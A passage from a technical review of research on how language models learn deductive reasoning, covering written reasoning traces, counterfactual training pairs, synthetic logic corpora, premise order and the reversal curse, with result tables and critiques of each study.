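A second task used stories about people who move objects between containers. In one, Nicholas puts a harmonica in a canvas bag and leaves the room, and Julia then moves the harmonica to a leather pouch. The correct answer to where Nicholas will look for it is "the canvas bag". The test stories had 20 events and several objects. Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on three kinds of traces.

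| What the model learned to write | Median length (tokens) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every event, each followed by the relevant locations and beliefs | 852 | 86.6 |
| Every event, each followed by a note on what just changed | 648 | 43.8 |
| Only the events that affect the answer | 38 | 69.4 |

The second kind of trace was a control for length. It was about three quarters as long as the first but gave the worst results, while traces of only 38 tokens did much better, so the content of a trace matters more than its length. The control is imperfect, though, because its notes never mention what anyone believes, while the full version ends with a line such as "Nicholas believes the harmonica is in the canvas bag", from which the model can copy the answer. The short traces also record the current answer after each event. The experiment therefore supports writing down the state, but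 someone first has to know what to include, and here the program that generated the training traces determined that in advance.

Nadgir and colleagues also looked for the same property in models not trained this way. They restricted two larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, to attending only to the prompt and their most recent tokens. With a window of 70 tokens, Qwen3-14B kept 75% of its usual accuracy on GSM8K, although its correct solutions averaged roughly 1,000 tokens or more. To keep 75%, it needed 400 tokens on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and 900 on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. Qwen3-32B needed 40, 400 and 600 tokens on the three benchmarks. When Qwen3-14B could attend to the same number of past tokens chosen at random, it kept 0%, 2% and 27% of its accuracy on them.

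These models can evidently rely largely on recent text, but the evidence is less direct than for the equations. A model that sees only randomly scattered earlier tokens can hardly write a coherent sentence, so its failure doesn't show a problem specific to reasoning. Information from outside the window may also still reach the model, because each recent token's activations can carry traces of the tokens before it. And the prompt was always visible, so the models could recompute a result that was no longer in view.

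### When written proofs help and when they hurt

Traces don't always help, even if they give the current state at every step. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, built a collection of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, such as "if *p*, then *p* or *q*". Each comes with a record of a search for a proof in Lean. The record alternates between commands and descriptions of what remains to be proved. If an attempt fails, a backtrack command returns the search to the last unfinished goal.

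The researchers fine-tuned some models to write this record before answering "true" or "false", and others to answer directly. They trained the models on statements whose records were no longer than the median, and tested them on statements with longer records. They compared different kinds of problem by depth, which is the number of distinct proof states in a record, and breadth, which is the number of different statements of a given size.

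The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 32 billion weights for the first three kinds of statement and 7 billion for the last.

| Statements | Shape | Direct answer | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of propositional logic | Broad, shallow | 78.6 | 88.3 |
| Only "if ... then" | Broad, shallow | 34.8 | 76.4 |
| Whether an item occurs in a list | Narrow | 100.0 | 96.6 |
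| The pigeonhole principle | Narrow, deep | 83.4 | 36.6 |

The pigeonhole principle states that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. The test uses variants in which each pigeon can enter only some of the holes, and the proofs can be extremely long. On this test, models that answered directly did better than models that wrote out steps, by up to 50 percentage points.

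The advantage on "if ... then" statements is much smaller than it looks. In training, 99% of these statements were true, but in the test only 14% were, so a direct model that had learned to answer "true" did very badly. If true and false statements count equally, the advantage of written records falls from 42 points to between 7 and 11. Written records still have an advantage for all four models in the table after this correction.

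The main problem on the deep statements was that the models often never finished. On average, 49% of attempts at pigeonhole statements reached the 32,000-token limit without an answer, and Tong and colleagues counted these as errors. Roughly 72% of the finished attempts were correct, which is still worse than answering directly. The list problems don't require a written record, because attention can compare one item with all the others at once. A written record goes through them step by step, which creates more chances for error.

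Tong and colleagues analyse a possible cause in a simpler task. The symbols form separate chains, and the model has to decide whether one symbol leads to another. The written version lists the symbols in the second one's chain before answering. A one-layer transformer mixes all these symbols together, and the only sign of a positive case is that the first symbol turns up again in the list. The longer the list, the fainter this sign. If *L* is the length of the input and *H* the width of the network (how many numbers it uses per token), accuracy is at most about

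½ + a constant × √*H* / *L*.

A chain twice as long therefore needs a network four times as wide, while a network that answers directly needs to be only twice as wide. But direct answers depend on correlations within each chain that hold over the short distances seen in training, and their error on longer distances grows with the number of chains.

The Kempner Institute's public summary of *Boule or Baguette?* gives this dilution as the likely reason traces hurt on deep problems. The paper more cautiously presents the simple task as a companion to the logic experiments and identifies unfinished output as the more important failure in those experiments. The simple task also requires very little inference. Every negative case pairs symbols from different chains, so a model can answer correctly by checking whether two symbols share a chain, without learning which comes first.

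The proof records describe the remaining goals after each command, much like the restated equations, so writing out the current state at each step is evidently not enough. One possible reason is that after a dead end, the model has to backtrack to a goal that may lie thousands of tokens earlier, and the recent text no longer determines the next step. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. The traces are formal proofs, not ordinary language, and the models imitated fixed examples instead of developing their own traces through reinforcement learning. All answers were "true" or "false", and length was the only distribution shift tested. The four kinds of statement also differ in vocabulary and in how proof search proceeds, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of breadth and depth.

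### Whether a trace has to make sense

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people read too much into traces in general. They accept that writing more tokens before the answer improves performance, but they object to treating these tokens as a record of reasoning that a user can interpret. For example, there is no evidence that a model has had a sudden insight when it writes "aha". They set aside the question of how the tokens help the model itself, though they suggest that the text may serve as a scaffold for fitting solutions.

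Their strongest evidence comes from mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step. In a second training set, they gave each maze the trace of a different maze but kept the correct path as the answer. Models trained on these irrelevant traces did slightly better than those trained on correct ones.

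In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, including Kambhampati, (2026) repeated the swap with word problems about quantities that depend on one another. They trained the models on problems with up to 15 operations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both studies.

| Training traces | Mazes like those in training | Word problems, up to 15 operations | Word problems, 20 operations |
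|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| From other problems | 83.3 | 81.7 | 16.5 |
| None | 10.0 | 87.6 | 18.0 |

On the word problems, training on irrelevant traces was worse than training on none. On problems with 20 operations, models trained on irrelevant traces scored close to the 15% they would have got by always answering zero, while models trained on correct traces scored 83.3%. So the maze result doesn't hold in general, and the content of a trace can matter a lot on problems longer than those in training.

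It is not clear why irrelevant traces helped so much in the mazes. Models trained without traces mostly failed, even though they also wrote the answer as a list of moves and so could do part of the work while writing it. The irrelevant traces may have taught the models something general about grids, or given them more tokens to compute with. Valmeekam and colleagues also mixed correct and irrelevant traces in different proportions. Accuracy fell at first as the share of irrelevant traces rose, then recovered when nearly all the traces were irrelevant. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

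A model trained only on correct traces can also produce a right answer after an invalid trace. In the word problems, 0.5% of correct answers followed an invalid trace at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Part of the increase is luck, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22 and zero is especially common. But at 23 operations, at least 30% of the invalid traces ended in the right answer, twice the share that would be right if the model always answered zero. In about half of them, the format and arithmetic were fine, and the error could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem. Usually a step had used the wrong quantity. Tong and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they checked one model's proof records in Lean. Only 39% of its correct answers on "if ... then" statements came with a correct record.

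Even one bad step makes a trace invalid. In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the opening of every training trace, about a fifth of its tokens. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace but was as accurate as the one trained on intact traces. The rest of each trace was still readable, though, and when they scrambled 29% of the tokens, accuracy at 20 operations fell to 43.5%.

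They also found that a trace can make a model seem to plan more than it does. Models trained on the original problems calculate almost nothing they don't need, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. But the training questions always asked for the last quantity in a chain. When the researchers asked about a different quantity in the same problem, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary calculations rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant facts. Nearly all the unnecessary quantities were ones needed to answer the original question. The models had partly learned to work toward the last quantity in the chain, although more than 90% of their correct solutions still calculated only what the new question required.

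### When a model can do without its trace

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ask which problems require a trace. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any computation with a fixed number of parallel stages can reach. One pass through a transformer, or any fixed number of passes, is such a computation. So if we replace a model's trace with text that doesn't depend on the trace, such as filler, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained. Any accuracy above the ceiling must therefore come from the content of the trace.

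The main test case in He and colleagues' paper is a puzzle with 60 possible states, closely related to the 60-state automaton for which Liu and colleagues expected no solution with a fixed number of layers. The model is given a sequence of moves and has to give the final state. If standard assumptions in complexity theory hold, a model that doesn't write down intermediate states can do no better than chance, or 1 in 60, on long sequences. Small transformers that wrote down the state after every move solved every length tested, up to 128 moves. When He and colleagues replaced the written states with filler, accuracy fell to chance, between 1.5% and 1.9%.

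These networks also had to write every state. When trained to write states only at regular intervals, they stayed at chance. Lack of capacity can't fully explain this, because a four-layer network trained on the state after each move could track about 30 moves in a single pass, and an eight-layer network could track about 110. A model can therefore solve short problems without a trace even if longer ones require it, and the length at which it starts to need one depends on its depth.

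Nobody knows the ceiling for ordinary mathematics problems, so the theorem doesn't predict a particular score. He et al. replaced the traces of four open reasoning models with filler and made them answer immediately. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, but the models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems. Shuffling the sentences of a trace had little effect, while shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the trace.

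The losses show that the models depended on something in their traces, but not that each step was a valid inference. A shuffled trace still contains the sentence that states the answer, so the model only has to find it. Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the problems in one competition after seeing the first half of its own trace, and that half already contained the answer for 38% of the problems. The theorems don't require a trace to be readable or correct, so a model can depend on a trace that would mislead a reader about how the model reached its answer.

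## What to put in the training data

If a network fails on unfamiliar problems because its training data rewarded shortcuts, removing those shortcuts from the data should improve its performance. Researchers can test this by changing the data while keeping the network and the test the same. Zhang and colleagues did this for one feature, the number of rules, and accuracy on labels-first problems improved but stayed low. Vompa and Tammet targeted many features at once and also changed how the networks learned.

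### A twin with the opposite answer

Vompa and Tammet built counterfactual pairs by giving each problem a twin with the opposite answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues had discarded surplus problems. To make a provable rules-first query unprovable, their program removes a rule or fact, usually replaces it with a similar one, and repeats this until no proof is left. A replacement rule has the same conclusion as the old one but different conditions, which don't complete a proof.

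The problem about Alice can serve as a small example. The facts are still that she is kind, tired and brave.

| | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | If kind and tired, then quiet | If kind and tired, then quiet |
| Rule 2 | If quiet, then careful | If quiet, then careful |
| Rule 3 | If careful and brave, then trusted | If quiet and rich, then trusted |
| Rule 4 | If rich, then trusted | If rich, then trusted |
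| Is Alice trusted? | Yes | No |

In the twin, forward chaining still adds "quiet" and "careful", but both rules that end in "trusted" now require "rich", which no fact or rule supplies. Each version has three facts, four rules (two of which end in "trusted"), and 13 adjectives. A model that guesses from any of these counts will give both versions the same answer and get one of them wrong.

The one remaining difference is that forward chaining adds conclusions for three rounds in the original but only two in the twin. The program limits such differences by choosing the removals that leave the longest chains of inference.

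The program makes an unprovable query provable by adding a rule that completes a proof and deleting another rule with the same conclusion. For example, replacing rule 4 of the twin with "If quiet, then trusted" would make it provable that Alice is trusted after two rounds.

In the original rules-first data, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer "true" is 0.277. The twins have about as many rules as the originals but the opposite answers, so their correlation is −0.247. When the originals and twins are combined, the correlation is 0.019. The correlation between the answer "true" and the number of times the query word appears falls from 0.431 to 0.078. The largest remaining correlation, between "true" and the number of rules that end in the query word, falls from 0.486 to 0.131.

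Vompa and Tammet also explain why twins are hard for a shortcut that simply adds up weighted features. Let φ be the list of a problem's features, *w* the list of weights, and Δφ the difference in features between two twins. To separate the twins' scores by a margin ε, the weights must satisfy

‖*w*‖ ≥ ε / ‖Δφ‖.

If the features differ by 0.01, a margin of 1 requires weights with a norm of at least 100, and weight decay penalizes weights that large. The argument doesn't cover more complicated shortcuts. For example, a network might learn to tell originals from twins, then apply the old correlation to the originals and its reverse to the twins.

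### Learning the steps and the answer together

The basic network had eight layers and about two million weights. It trained on rules-first problems up to depth 6, and the main test used labels-first problems.

Vompa and Tammet made two further changes to the training. One was to train the network jointly on direct answers and answers with written steps. Each problem has two continuations, one with only the answer and one with the steps of forward chaining followed by the answer. Each continuation can attend to the problem but not to the other continuation, so the network cannot copy the direct answer from the steps. The same weights produce both, so whatever the network learns about deriving "quiet" from "kind" and "tired" can also help it answer directly.

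The two continuations did not need to be in the same sequence. Networks trained on separate examples of each kind got 85.3% of direct answers correct on the labels-first test, compared with 85.7% when both were in one sequence. A network trained only on direct answers got 65.6%.

The other change was to the attention mask, which determines which tokens each token can draw on. In most language models, a token can draw only on earlier ones, so if "Alice is tired" comes after rule 1, the model processes the rule before it has the fact. Vompa and Tammet let every token in the problem draw on every other one. BERT already reads text this way and still failed, so the mask alone can't be the solution.

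They trained networks with all 16 combinations of four choices: joint training, the mask, the pairs, and the usual second step in each layer, which transforms each token separately. The table shows the average effect of each choice on the accuracy of direct answers, in percentage points.

| Change | Labels first, depth 0–6 | Labels first, depth 7–12 | Rules first, depth 0–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | +18.9 | +5.3 | +19.6 |
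| Mask that shows the whole problem | +8.4 | +2.8 | +7.7 |
| Pairs, with joint training | +7.1 | +9.2 | −0.5 |
| Pairs, without joint training | −0.6 | +2.2 | −27.5 |
| Second step in each layer | −2.4 | −0.9 | −4.3 |

With joint training, the pairs improved accuracy on the unfamiliar generator but barely changed it on the familiar one. This is what one would expect if shortcuts had been part of the cause.

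The pairs also double the number of training problems, so Vompa and Tammet ran a check using only half the originals and their twins. Accuracy on labels-first problems up to depth 6 was 85.1%, compared with 76.9% after training on the same number of problems without twins. Training on all the originals and all the twins gave 85.2%. The extra problems therefore explain little of the gain, although the gain varied considerably across the three runs. On the modified labels-first problems, the same check found a gain of only 1.5 points, from 94.5%.

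Joint training had a larger effect than the pairs on problems up to depth 6, and it improved accuracy even when the shortcuts were still in the data. So besides relying on shortcuts, the networks had trouble learning the rule from answers alone.

### When a network has nothing else to learn from

A network with none of the four changes got 87.9% of familiar rules-first problems right. Adding only the pairs cut this to 55.7%, close to chance, which suggests that most of the original score came from shortcuts.

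Each small step of training has to reduce the error, and learning to count rules does so immediately. Forward chaining reduces the error on deeper problems only when several layers work together. A network that derives "quiet" but can't use it in the next step still can't determine whether Alice is trusted. Once the pairs make counting useless, training may find no small change that helps a weak network. Including written steps in the training data provides one, because "quiet" is then itself a token to predict, and predicting it correctly reduces the error even if the rest of the chain is wrong.

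Vompa and Tammet offer this explanation as an intuition, and their results don't settle whether it is correct. The training data included many problems that need at most one round of inference, so the networks always had something simple to learn. A network with the pairs and the new mask, but without joint training, still reached 83.3% on familiar problems. Some of the low averages may come from runs that failed to train.

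The pairs also changed the kinds of errors in the written steps. Errors by networks trained without them were mostly conclusions that didn't follow from the premises, while networks trained with them made such errors about as often as they missed valid conclusions. This makes sense, because each pair contains one case where an inference is allowed and a very similar one where it isn't.

### From 8 layers to 128

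Even with joint training, the mask and the pairs, an eight-layer network's direct answers were less accurate than its written ones. Adding more layers made them equally accurate. The table shows the percentage of labels-first problems that networks with all three changes got right.

| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | Written, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Written, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
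| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 24 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 70.0 | 91.0 |
| 48 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 76.2 | 93.9 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

In networks with 48 or more layers, direct answers were within one percentage point of the accuracy of answers with written steps at every proof depth used in training. Written steps kept an advantage on deeper proofs. In the eight-layer network, increasing the number of attention heads from 4 to 16 raised direct accuracy only to 90.6%, and training four times as long instead raised it to 87.2%.

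Without joint training, adding layers did not help. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers scored 65.6%, 53.9% and 61.6%. The 16-layer network probably failed to train, since it scored close to chance even on familiar problems, where the other two scored about 83%.

Ordinary training has apparently not given much larger models the same ability. Vompa and Tammet tested open models with around 30 billion weights. When the models answered directly, their accuracy on labels-first problems fell to chance at depth 2 and beyond. One of them, Qwen3, got more than 90% right when it wrote out its steps.

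The researchers used a probe that needs no training to see how the small networks reached their direct answers. They took the internal state at each word after each layer, rotated it to line up with the final layer, and checked whether the network would have answered "provable" or "unprovable" from that state. In the deeper networks, the probe could increasingly tell which of the other words in a problem were provable. In Alice's case, that would mean identifying "quiet" and "careful" as provable, as well as "trusted", as forward chaining requires.

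In a second measurement, when every rule had three conditions, the answer to a depth-6 query became readable after about six layers, which fits one round per layer. When every rule had one condition, the answer became readable after about three layers. With one-condition rules, a network can save layers by combining "if A then B" and "if B then C" into "if A then C", which halves the chain each time. The networks may mix these two methods. Neither explains why it took 48 layers to match written answers on problems of depth 6.

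This method would be difficult to apply to ordinary text. The networks received every token with a label marking it as part of a fact, a condition or a conclusion, so they hardly had to interpret language. A program can build twins only because it can recompute the correct answer after every edit. Vompa and Tammet add that pairs make training harder and leave some complex features in place, and that the mask is hard to adapt to multi-turn conversations.

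### Quoting the rule at every step

The networks in these experiments had to infer the rule from examples. Hu and colleagues instead put the rule in the prompt, as a short program for column addition, and trained models to follow it. At each step, the model quotes the line it is carrying out and then writes the new values. For 59 + 13, it quotes "total = digit1 + digit2 + carry", calculates 9 + 3 + 0 = 12, and records the digit 2 and the carry 1. The next pass gives 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 72.

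After fine-tuning on only 100 such examples, with numbers of one to five digits, GPT-3.5 got more than 95% of 12-digit sums right, over 40 percentage points more than after training on ordinary written steps. Llama-2-7B, trained on about 500,000 examples, got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% after training on ordinary written steps.

One likely reason is that ordinary steps leave the rule implicit. A line such as "7 + 6 + 0 = 3" doesn't show that the 0 is a carry from the previous column, so the model has to work this out from examples. The quoted version names each quantity. It also rewrites the current values after every operation, which helps by itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the whole gain comes from the quoted rule.

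The size of the gain for GPT-3.5 also depends on the very small training set. With 100 examples, ordinary steps worked even worse than direct answers, perhaps because they conflicted with the way the model already added. The steps worked much better with 5,000 examples.

In every remaining error, the model chose the right line of the program but carried it out wrongly. For example, when told to remove the last digit from the list 9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, 7, a model would occasionally remove two. Such errors fit a model that applies rules imperfectly better than one that matches whole problems to similar examples. However, addition requires no search, because the program determines which line comes next. In a proof, the model must also decide which of many applicable rules is worth using.

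### The same question in several forms

Training data can also vary whatever shouldn't affect the answer, so that relying on it doesn't help the model. Describing each family graph in more ways helped small networks learn relations, and renaming variables at random restored accuracy on logical formulas. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, applied this approach to arithmetic problems in which some quantities depend on others. They shuffled the sentences in each training question and added up to four irrelevant ones, while keeping the answer the same.

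Llama-3.2-3B was fine-tuned on problems that need two or three steps and tested on problems that need one to four. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training data | Sentences in solution order | Sentences in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 77.6 | 37.8 |
| Original questions with varied solutions | 79.6 | 32.9 |
| Varied questions | 80.8 | 80.8 |

Varying the solutions also gave the model more worked examples, but it made the results on reversed questions slightly worse. So more data was not enough, and the variation had to be in the part of the problem that changed in the test. The model trained on varied questions also held up better with up to 40 irrelevant sentences. In a related experiment, a probe of a model's attention could predict more accurately which sentences the model needed.

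Asking a model to paraphrase a question eight times and taking the most common answer was less effective. It raised accuracy on reversed questions to 62.6%, but lowered it to 64.6% on questions already in a helpful order.

A model can become more consistent without learning a more general method of solving the problems. Training on the varied questions raised accuracy only from 32.0% to 37.5% on four-step problems in solution order, which were longer than any in training. The test also used the same sentence templates as the training data. Yao and colleagues left true paraphrases, which express the same content in different language, to future work. Even simple changes don't always help. Ariyani and colleagues found that training with facts in varied positions made one model worse at some problems.

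### Logic problems for large models

Small networks can train on nothing but logic. A large model has already read trillions of tokens, so the practical question is whether adding some artificial logic problems improves its reasoning in general. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, built a collection called FLD around a small set of basic inference rules from which all others follow. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, extended it and set out four principles for such data:

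1. The statements should have arbitrary content. If every example of "if A then B" mentions the Earth, a model could learn a rule that works only for the Earth.
2. Some examples should look as if a conclusion follows when it doesn't. For instance, a rule requires both A and B, but only A is given.
3. The proofs should vary in length and use the basic rules as well as common compound ones, such as deriving "if not B, then not A" from "if A then B".
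4. Each logical statement should appear in many wordings.

The second principle resembles the counterfactual pairs because both teach a model when an inference fails. The researchers fine-tuned two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, on 100,000 problems from the new collection. They did the same with FLD and two older collections, RuleTaker and PARARULE-Plus, then tested the models on 31 benchmarks outside the training collections. The last two columns show average scores.

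| Training collection | Vocabulary | Inference rules | 8 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.9 | 60.0 |
| PARARULE-Plus | up to 100 words | 2 | 48.1 | 60.4 |
| RuleTaker | up to 100 words | 2 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
| FLD | about 15,000 | 13 | 51.9 | 64.2 |
| Extended FLD | about 100,000 | about 50 | 52.0 | 64.4 |

In the larger model, the extended collection raised the average on logic benchmarks from 57.4 to 66.1, on programming from 46.2 to 52.4 and on mathematics from 60.0 to 63.3. It only slightly improved scores on tests that depend mainly on knowledge. The gains can't come only from practice with the format of logic problems, because PARARULE-Plus had almost no effect.

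It is less clear that the four principles explain the differences. PARARULE-Plus and RuleTaker match on every feature that Morishita and colleagues compare, yet RuleTaker helped much more. Dropping one principle at a time lowered the smaller model's average by 0.6 to 1.4 points, so most of the gain remained. A vocabulary of 100 words gave the same average on logic benchmarks as one of 100,000. Llama had presumably already learned from ordinary text that a sentence can be about anything. The same result would be surprising in a network trained from scratch.

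Removing the misleading premises caused the largest drop in performance. But training on FLD, whose misleading premises were randomly generated, worked nearly as well as training on the extended collection, so carefully designed near misses may add little.

The training method mattered more than any of the principles. Morishita and colleagues used an algorithm that keeps the weights close to their earlier values. Without it, the models did worse than before training on logic problems, probably because thousands of invented facts displaced facts about the world they had learned earlier.

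Other results with artificial problems are mostly positive but uneven. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) fine-tuned two small models on problems that mix logic and numbers and improved their scores on outside tests of logic and mathematics. One model gained 10.2 points on FOLIO, a logic benchmark written in natural language. *DeduCE* (2025) found that fine-tuning had contrasting effects on artificial deduction problems and on GSM8K, so improving on one does not guarantee improving on the other.

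Two 2026 studies trained models with rewards instead of worked examples (covered in a later section), but their results are also relevant to what the training data should contain. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on synthetic problems improved results on every real benchmark tested, though training on real problems of the same kind as the test improved them more.

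Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, used a safeguard much like the counterfactual pairs. Each problem offers several possible conclusions, all with proofs of the same depth. A program then breaks every proof but one by removing or reversing a single premise in each, so the wrong options look much like the right one. Training on these problems raised the average score on eight mathematics and reasoning benchmarks by up to 10.66 points. The gain was largest when the problems used "and", "or", "not" and "for all" as well as "if ... then". With simpler logic, the improvement soon levelled off.

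### Logic before ordinary text

Developers could also introduce logic much earlier. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a network with 254 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens of formal derivations before any natural language. They then replaced its vocabulary, kept its other weights and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Since the original symbols were gone, anything that carried over had to be in how the network processes text.

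The network that started with logic averaged 87.4% on 17 elementary language tasks, compared with 77.3% for one that started directly with web text. Starting with nested brackets gave 80.3%, and starting with procedures such as sorting gave 76.8%, so formal data in general did not produce the same gain. Logic had hardly any advantage at predicting ordinary text, where brackets did equally well, and all four networks scored similarly on grammar tests.

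The 17 tasks include changing word forms and reading comprehension, so the results provide little evidence about deduction. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one network trained first on formal data reached 80%. This selection favours those networks over the one trained first on web text, but it doesn't explain why starting with logic worked better than starting with brackets or sorting.

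Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, mixed logic, planning and equation problems into the ordinary text instead. The networks became better at predicting the answers to reasoning questions, and slightly better at predicting ordinary text. The best mixture was about one third artificial problems. The researchers added these problems without removing any text, so those networks also trained on more data. They measured the probability the networks assigned to the right answers, rather than how often the networks gave them, because networks with fewer than 100 million weights seldom follow instructions well enough to be scored. The researchers call it an open question whether the benefit would last in larger networks.

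## The order of premises, steps, examples and training stages

The premises in a problem, the steps in a proof and the examples in a training run all come in some order, and developers also choose the order of training stages that use different kinds of data. In logic, the order of the premises doesn't affect what follows from them, and a step only has to come after the steps it depends on. Only experiments can show which order works best for examples and stages.

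### The same premises in a different order

The answer to the problem about Alice is the same whichever rule comes first. But *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found that the order of the rules affected how well the models of the time solved such problems. The researchers adapted SimpleLogic problems whose proofs use 4 to 12 rules, and listed the rules in different orders. Every query had a proof, and an answer counted only if the model wrote out a fully valid one, so a model could not score by guessing.

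They measured each order with Kendall's τ. If *C* pairs of rules are in the same order as in the proof, *D* pairs are in the opposite order, and there are *n* rules, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

The proof about Alice uses rules 1, 2 and 3, in that order. Listing them in the same order gives τ = 1, and listing them as 3, 2, 1 gives τ = −1. The order 2, 1, 3 reverses one of the three pairs, so τ is 1/3. The table shows the percentage of valid proofs for problems with 12 rules, all of which are needed for the proof.

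| Model | τ = 1 (proof order) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them. GPT-4-turbo did better when that order was completely reversed than when it was slightly shuffled, perhaps because it could then work backwards from the query. Adding irrelevant rules made the effect of order larger.

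The models tended to use the rules in the order they appeared, and when the next rule did not yet apply, they often invented the missing fact. The share of PaLM 2-L's proofs with an invented fact rose from 8.5% when the rules were in proof order to 30.0% when they were in reverse order. Forward chaining requires checking every condition before applying a rule, and these models often skipped that check.

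Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences in 220 school problems, which lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 94.1% to 85.0%. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, spends half of the remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The text then mentions that he lost 10 bills on the way home. The correct answer is 240, because he lost them before he spent anything, but all four models got it wrong. One subtracted the 10 bills at the end and answered 290. The drop is probably larger than for a random order, because the researchers searched for orders that made a model fail. Sentence order in a story also usually indicates the order of events, so these errors are not purely logical.

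### Do newer models still depend on the order?

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Verbalization*, tested somewhat newer models, though none from the past year. They had GPT-4o list the conditions of a mathematics problem in the order a reference solution uses them, then rewrite the problem with the conditions in that order or in reverse.

Putting the conditions in solution order raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K and MATH, and of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME problems. Reversing them usually lowered accuracy, but by less than the solution order raised it, and GPT-4o on AIME and GPT-3.5 on MATH did slightly better on the reversed problems than on the originals. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the order only marginally affected how often its most frequent answer was correct, but the solution order made it more likely to find the right answer at least once in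 several attempts.

Listing the conditions in solution order also gives a hint about what to do first, which would help a person too, so these gains do not come only from removing an obstacle. The reversed problems are a better test of whether order does harm, and the results on them are weaker.

Zhou and colleagues propose that models learn from human text to discuss information in the order it appears, and that this tendency hinders reasoning. They gave 12 models nonsense problems full of invented words and measured how much the order of those words in the answer differed from their order in the problem. Models that changed the order more ranked higher on public leaderboards for coding and mathematics, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85.

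However, the score also rises when an answer repeats terms without reordering them. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the length of the longer one. If the original order is "abc", an answer that goes through it three times ("abcabcabc") scores 6/9, the same as an answer that reverses it ("cba", 2/3). Reasoning models write long answers that return to the same terms repeatedly, so they would score high even if they never changed the order.

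Attempts to remove the effect gave mixed results. Fine-tuning on 1,000 problems whose conditions were in a different order from the solution raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH from 38.9% to 44.4%, but lowered Mixtral-8x7B's from 29.6% to 20.4% and left Gemma 3's unchanged. Asking the models to reorder the conditions before solving was no more reliable. One possible cause is the usual left-to-right attention mask, which Vompa and Tammet replaced with one that shows the whole problem.

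### Facts learned in one direction

Order also affects what a model can recall from training. A model that has learned "A is the father of B" often cannot answer "Who is the father of B?", a failure researchers call the reversal curse. One explanation is that the model lacks the rule that connects the two directions. Another is that it learned only to predict later words from earlier ones, so it can recall B when given A but not A when given B.

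Zhu and colleagues separated these explanations by varying the relation and the order independently. All the questions in the table are about the sentence "A is the father of B".

| | Gives A, asks for B | Gives B, asks for A |
|---|---|---|
| Same relation | A is the father of whom? | Who is the father of B? |
| Inverse relation | Who is the son of A? | B is the son of whom? |

Accuracy was far lower when the question gave B and asked for A, whichever relation it used, including symmetric relations such as "friend". The failure on "Who is the father of B?" is the most informative. A missing rule cannot explain it, because the training text states the answer and no inference is needed.

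Two further tests support the explanation based on order. When the training text stated people's jobs in both orders ("A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A"), accuracy on jobs was nearly the same in both directions. Zhu and colleagues also trained a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Its accuracy on facts about people was about four points higher in the reverse direction than in the forward direction. They consider this comparison only qualitative because their method for fine-tuning the diffusion model was still immature.

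The tests show that a reversal failure is poor evidence that a network has not learned a rule, and that stating facts in both directions largely prevents the failure. They do not show that the networks had learned the rule, because a network can answer the questions that give A by recalling whose name came after A's. The researchers did not check whether reversal failures have the same cause in models with ordinary pre-training.

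### How many orders a proof allows

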